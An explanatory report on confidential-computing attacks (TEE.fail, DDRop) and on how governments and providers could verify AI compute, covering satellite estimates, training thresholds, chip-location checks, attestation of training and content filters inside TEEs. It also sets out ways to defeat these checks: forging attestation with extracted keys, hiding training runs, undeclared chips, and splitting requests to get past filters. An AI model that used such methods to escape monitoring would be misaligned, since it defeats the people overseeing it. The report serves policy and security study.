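In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small circuit board called an interposer between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers, whereas earlier attacks of this kind worked only on the older DDR4.

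The attack is possible because the memory encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the scrambled result depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Suppose a program signs a document and writes each bit of its secret key, in turn, to the same memory location. An observer would see only two ciphertexts there, and their order would reveal the key, except for which one stands for 1. Real signing programs are more complicated, but the researchers used the same weakness to extract Intel's attestation keys. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential VM, but not the processor's own attestation key.

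Someone with an Intel attestation key can sign a false report for any computer, including one with no protection. This also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on a confidential VM on the CPU. An attacker who can fake the VM can pass off work on an unprotected GPU as protected.

Encryption that changes with every write would prevent this. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had it, but server designs left it out because they have to protect far more memory. Adding it back requires a new encryption circuit in the processor, so a software update can't fix the servers already in use.

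*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack, in which an interposer built from $159 of parts drops chosen writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. SEV-SNP and TDX prevent a hypervisor from restoring old data, but not a device on the memory wiring.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to read another VM's memory and to forge the measurement of a malicious VM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the memory read worked only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode blocks the memory read but not the forged measurement, which is more useful to a dishonest operator. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

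### Why the chip makers call these attacks out of scope

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on Intel's products.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, defends this boundary. It describes a design in which users need not trust the company that runs the hypervisor but must trust the company that houses the machine not to attack the hardware. In today's clouds, these are usually the same company. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what such technology should protect against.

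Both positions make sense for different buyers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may worry mostly about hackers and dishonest administrators, and the chip makers' threat model covers both. Meta, Apple and Google go further and promise that even they can't read a user's data. Processors alone can't support that promise if the company owns the building.

Hardware ledgers and guarded buildings give some protection against physical attacks. A guarded data centre makes it hard for outsiders to install an interposer. They could instead buy an Intel server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to imitate a protected machine, but a phone that accepts only machines in a ledger would reject the imitation. Meta can also remove a processor from its log if someone publishes that processor's key. Trail of Bits recommended also keeping records of who has handled each processor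 and using seals that show tampering.

### When the operator is the adversary

How much each attack matters depends on who is attacking.

| Attacker | Most useful attack | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Forged attestation with a key from another server | Hardware ledger; getting users' traffic to the fake server |
| A technician at the site | Interposer | Needs control of the host software too; tamper seals; random routing |
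| An administrator of the host software | Side channels and unpatched flaws | Locked-down host software; patches; software that hides its memory accesses |
| The whole company | Any of these, or a change to the app | Outside companies, public logs and researchers |

Random routing limits what a technician can gain from an interposer on one server, but not what the company can gain, because the company controls the routing. With one extracted Intel attestation key, it could in principle send everyone's requests to unprotected servers that all use the key to pass as the same approved machine. Each phone has data only on its own connection, so it couldn't detect that one processor appeared to be answering millions of people. Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust makes this harder, because a forged Intel attestation report alone would not be enough.

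The operator employs the building's guards, so they don't protect users from the operator, which also decides which machines enter the ledger. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention other ways to get physical access, such as tampering during delivery and government orders. An operator under such an order could let the authorities in without breaking its own security rules.

A dishonest operator would probably prefer a side channel to an interposer. It could add the attack program to its host software and run it on thousands of servers without sending anyone into the building. The program would not change the VM's measurement or appear in the transparency log, because both normally leave out the host. TDXRay-style attacks are therefore the most serious threat from such an operator, although nobody has shown that they work on a busy commercial server. The most direct defences are to make the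 inference software hide its memory accesses and to let outsiders check the host software, as Apple has promised for its servers in Google's data centres.

Having different companies run the hardware and the software also helps. *Attestable Audit* (2026) argues that a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to the machine, and suggests a neutral cloud company as host. If an AI company rents its protected servers from such a host, its own staff can't install an interposer, and the host doesn't write the app or choose the software inside the VM. Meta and Google run their private services in their own data centres, so their users don't have this protection.

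## What can governments and other outsiders verify about AI computing?

Governments that want to regulate AI often start with computing power, because it is hard to hide. Someone can email an algorithm or copy a data set without leaving much trace. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which come from a handful of chip makers and run in buildings that can draw as much power as a city. Outsiders can count the chips as companies sell them and watch the buildings go up, but finding out what the chips are doing is much harder.

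### Estimating a site from above

An AI data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory on a satellite image, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of large cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

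Permits provide some of the missing information. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less.

Since almost all the electricity turns into heat, the cooling equipment is a guide to the computing hardware:

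IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

The overhead is a little more than 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and the network. Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans.

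Epoch AI's method for estimating cooling capacity worked well at one of Google's buildings in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This confirms the cooling estimate, but not the conversion from cooling capacity to computing power. In other comparisons, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit that reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

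Mistaking one type of cooling for another can make a power estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are difficult to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

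### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a campus of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone, where the roofs had few cooling towers, and kept four buildings with dense cooling. The estimate then runs as follows, with some figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*:

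1. The cooling on the four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that means it could remove somewhere between 286 and 400 MW of heat.
2. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, which reduces the 286 MW to about 217 MW. Epoch AI lists 216 MW.
3. One of the four buildings was not yet running. The other three have 170 MW.
4. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.5 kW per chip, so 170 MW supports about 113,000 chips.
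5. About 105,000 of these are Huawei's Ascend 910C, each worth 0.76 H100-equivalents. With 8,000 older and slower chips, the total comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Several clues suggested that the three buildings were running. Water vapour hung above some of the cooling towers at one of them. Some fans also had coloured "ghosts" in the images, a sign that they were turning, because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments.

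The chip type is less certain because satellite images don't show what is inside a building. Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. Their 90% confidence interval for computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of their estimate for Colossus 2, so the main finding, that Huawei is far behind, doesn't depend on the exact number.

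### What the images leave out

A site that trains models looks the same from above as one that answers users' questions. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many users, and Huawei designed its servers for both training and answering questions. The chips there could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, or in about twice that time with 16-bit numbers. An observer who saw the fans running for a month could not tell whether Huawei had trained a large model or run chatbots.

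The electricity supplier might learn more, because a large training run causes a site's power demand to pulse. But the filler software that Meta uses to protect the grid also removes those pulses, and anyone who wanted to hide a training run could do the same.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. Imagery can show that a declared site exists and roughly how large it is, and it can reveal large undeclared sites.

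### Training thresholds

The law already uses computing power in several ways. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
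| US export controls | Chip performance and destination | In force |
| Chip measures in the US defence bill | Sales of advanced chips to China, location of exported chips | Text released, not yet law |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California requires developers to publish a report on each new model above the state's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

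A threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and it also spares small companies. But it works only while training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and compute is becoming a less reliable guide. According to Anthropic, most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, so California's duty to report on each new model would not cover them.

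As algorithms improve, developers can also match a model's capabilities while staying below a fixed computing threshold that the original exceeded. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. At the estimated sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a developer could have matched it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by the following June.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but also smaller developers that are harder to observe. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 29 days while drawing about 16 MW. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites planned for at least about 100 MW.

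The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The threshold therefore serves as a first filter, which is easier to defend than using it as a measure of danger. In both the EU and California, however, regulators depend mainly on the developer's own count of the computation used. Outside estimates are a weak check on that count, since those for Claude models were typically too high.

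### Export controls and chip location

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In early December, it still allowed sales of NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, case by case. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the proposed AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Blackwell, Hopper's successor, for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill.

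The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House of Representatives could vote on it that week.

The case for export controls rests on how few advanced chips China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s, if exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, three million of them would have about 37 times the computing power estimated for Horinger. NVIDIA has argued that bans push Chinese customers towards Huawei and help it improve.

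Controls on sales don't stop a buyer from shipping chips onwards. The Chip Security Act, which Congress considered for the defence package, would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, or a "ping", in which the chip signals its location.

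A ping can rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back:

maximum distance = reply time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 km away by cable. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and puts it in another machine near the server.

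The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. There is no written record of this, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Its own products give Foster's account some support. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which customers use to monitor their chips, could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

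*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) identifies weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman has no legal training, and the final text may not share these weaknesses. That version allowed up to a year before exported chips needed a security mechanism. It also called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

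The largest known evasion involved processor dies rather than smuggled finished chips. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the chip manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies that reached Huawei through a proxy company. These dies could provide as much computing power as about a million H100s, or 12 sites like Horinger. Even the highest estimates of chip smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands. Location checks on NVIDIA's exports would have missed the dies, so a reliable count has to start at the factory.

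Counting chips also doesn't show who uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a "know your customer" scheme, the kind of identity check banks perform, to learn how China uses computing power.

### Proving what a chip did

Phones use attestation to check which software a server is running. In principle, regulators could also use it to check which model a company is running or what data trained it, without seeing the model or the data.

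Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that produces signed evidence of AI operations, using an Intel TDX confidential VM and an NVIDIA H100. The developer runs an operation, such as fine-tuning a model, inside the VM. The system takes fingerprints of the program, its inputs and its outputs, adds the GPU's own attestation, and has the processor sign the result. The signed evidence might show that a particular training program turned model A and data set B into model C. Later evidence could show that a given answer came from model C.

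Training data makes this difficult. A large data set doesn't fit in the VM's protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from a disk that the host controls. The host could change a record at any time, and an ordinary fingerprint would depend on the order. The system therefore fingerprints each record as it enters the VM and combines the results in a way that ignores order. In simplified form:

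data set fingerprint = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + … + h(record n)

Here h is a hash function. The sum is the same in any order, but changing one record changes it.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. This figure probably excludes the slowdown from ordinary confidential computing, since their goal was to add little to that slowdown. They also checked the protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws, and it found none under their assumptions.

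A fingerprint does not show what is in a data set. A regulator who wants to know whether it included private medical records needs a trusted party to inspect the data, or an attested program that searches the data and reports only the answer.

The same approach could support compute thresholds. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

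If a developer proved that a model had 100 billion parameters and had trained on 20 trillion tokens, a regulator could calculate that training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the parameters active for each token.

### Why attestation is not enough

An attestation proves that a computation happened, but it can't rule out other computations. A developer could attest everything it runs on 90,000 chips and secretly train a model on another 10,000. To detect this, regulators would need a complete list of the developer's chips and an account of what each one did, so undeclared chips would again be a problem.

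The regulator also cannot assume that the evidence is genuine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leave side channels to other defences. These exclusions are common when a customer rents a server, but here the party under inspection owns the machines and may have months alone with them. Researchers have already extracted Intel attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and a government could spend far more.

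Attestation also relies on a few chip makers. China would have little reason to accept a certificate signed by Intel or NVIDIA, which the US government might compel to cooperate, and the United States would have the same doubt about Huawei. Much of the hardware, including NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, can't yet be verified this way.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a program produced a given output, without requiring trust in a chip maker. Allen and colleagues note that checking a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. Producing one is harder, and Chantasantitam and colleagues say that systems based on such proofs have not matched trusted hardware in efficiency and scale, even for models much simpler than a chatbot.

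Proposals for international agreements are designed to avoid relying on any single mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

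*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors its use. The design would be open source so rival governments could inspect it. The enclosure addresses physical attacks more directly than today's TEEs do, but the proposal requires new hardware and would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

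Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. Suppose a developer records every training step and inspectors re-run a random sample on a computer that both sides trust. The chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − share of false steps)^(number of steps checked)

If 1% of the recorded steps are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspectors would have to allow for small discrepancies. Sampling can't find work that the developer never recorded. Still, sampling, monitoring devices and whistleblowers together would make large-scale cheating much riskier, which may be enough for a treaty.

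### When the provider can't see the work

Confidential computing can make oversight harder, because it hides a customer's work even from the cloud company. The company can still calculate the most computing the customer could have done. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. The company could then report that the customer may have passed the EU's threshold but can't have passed California's with that rental alone.

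Misuse by ordinary users is harder to handle, because it depends on what they write. A chatbot company normally scans users' messages for things like requests for help with cyberattacks. Its staff also review some messages, which they can't do if the company can't read them.

The usual solution is to run the check inside the TEE. Meta, for example, uses a separate protected model to check whether WhatsApp summaries meet its standards. Such a filter can block an answer without reporting it to anyone, so the user loses little privacy. But it can't easily detect someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions, because services like Apple's and Meta's discard each request and hide who sent it. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing is meant to fill this gap for business customers.

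Some companies also want a way to get content out of encrypted systems. In November 2025, OpenAI said its plans for encrypting ChatGPT messages included automated systems that would look for safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might reach a small group of human reviewers. The case for letting reviewers see content is strong when a life is at stake and blocking an answer would not be enough.

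Privacy advocates worry that a provider able to extract messages about planned violence would go on to extract messages about other things. It could do so by changing the filter, and a government could order it to. If the provider keeps the filter's contents secret, outsiders could see from a transparency log that the filter had changed, but not how. The TEE could publish a signed count of how many messages had left it, which would at least expose a sudden increase.

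Filtering errors are a problem even when the provider is honest. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 900 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones. If reviewers read every flagged request, more than 99.9% of them would be from people who had done nothing wrong. A provider would need a far more accurate filter, or several in sequence, before sending any requests to human reviewers.

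Designers can limit how much a check reveals. For example, Apple's fraud protection passes along eight bits of information when it issues an anonymous credential. That is enough to sort users into 256 groups but too little to carry the text of a message. Apple doesn't disclose what the bits mean, so outsiders can more easily verify how much information is passed along than what it is for.

A regulator could use attestation to confirm that an approved filter had checked every request, without reading any of them. Someone independent would have to examine the filter to judge how well it works. Publishing it would let anyone examine it, but would also let attackers practise against it until they found a way past.
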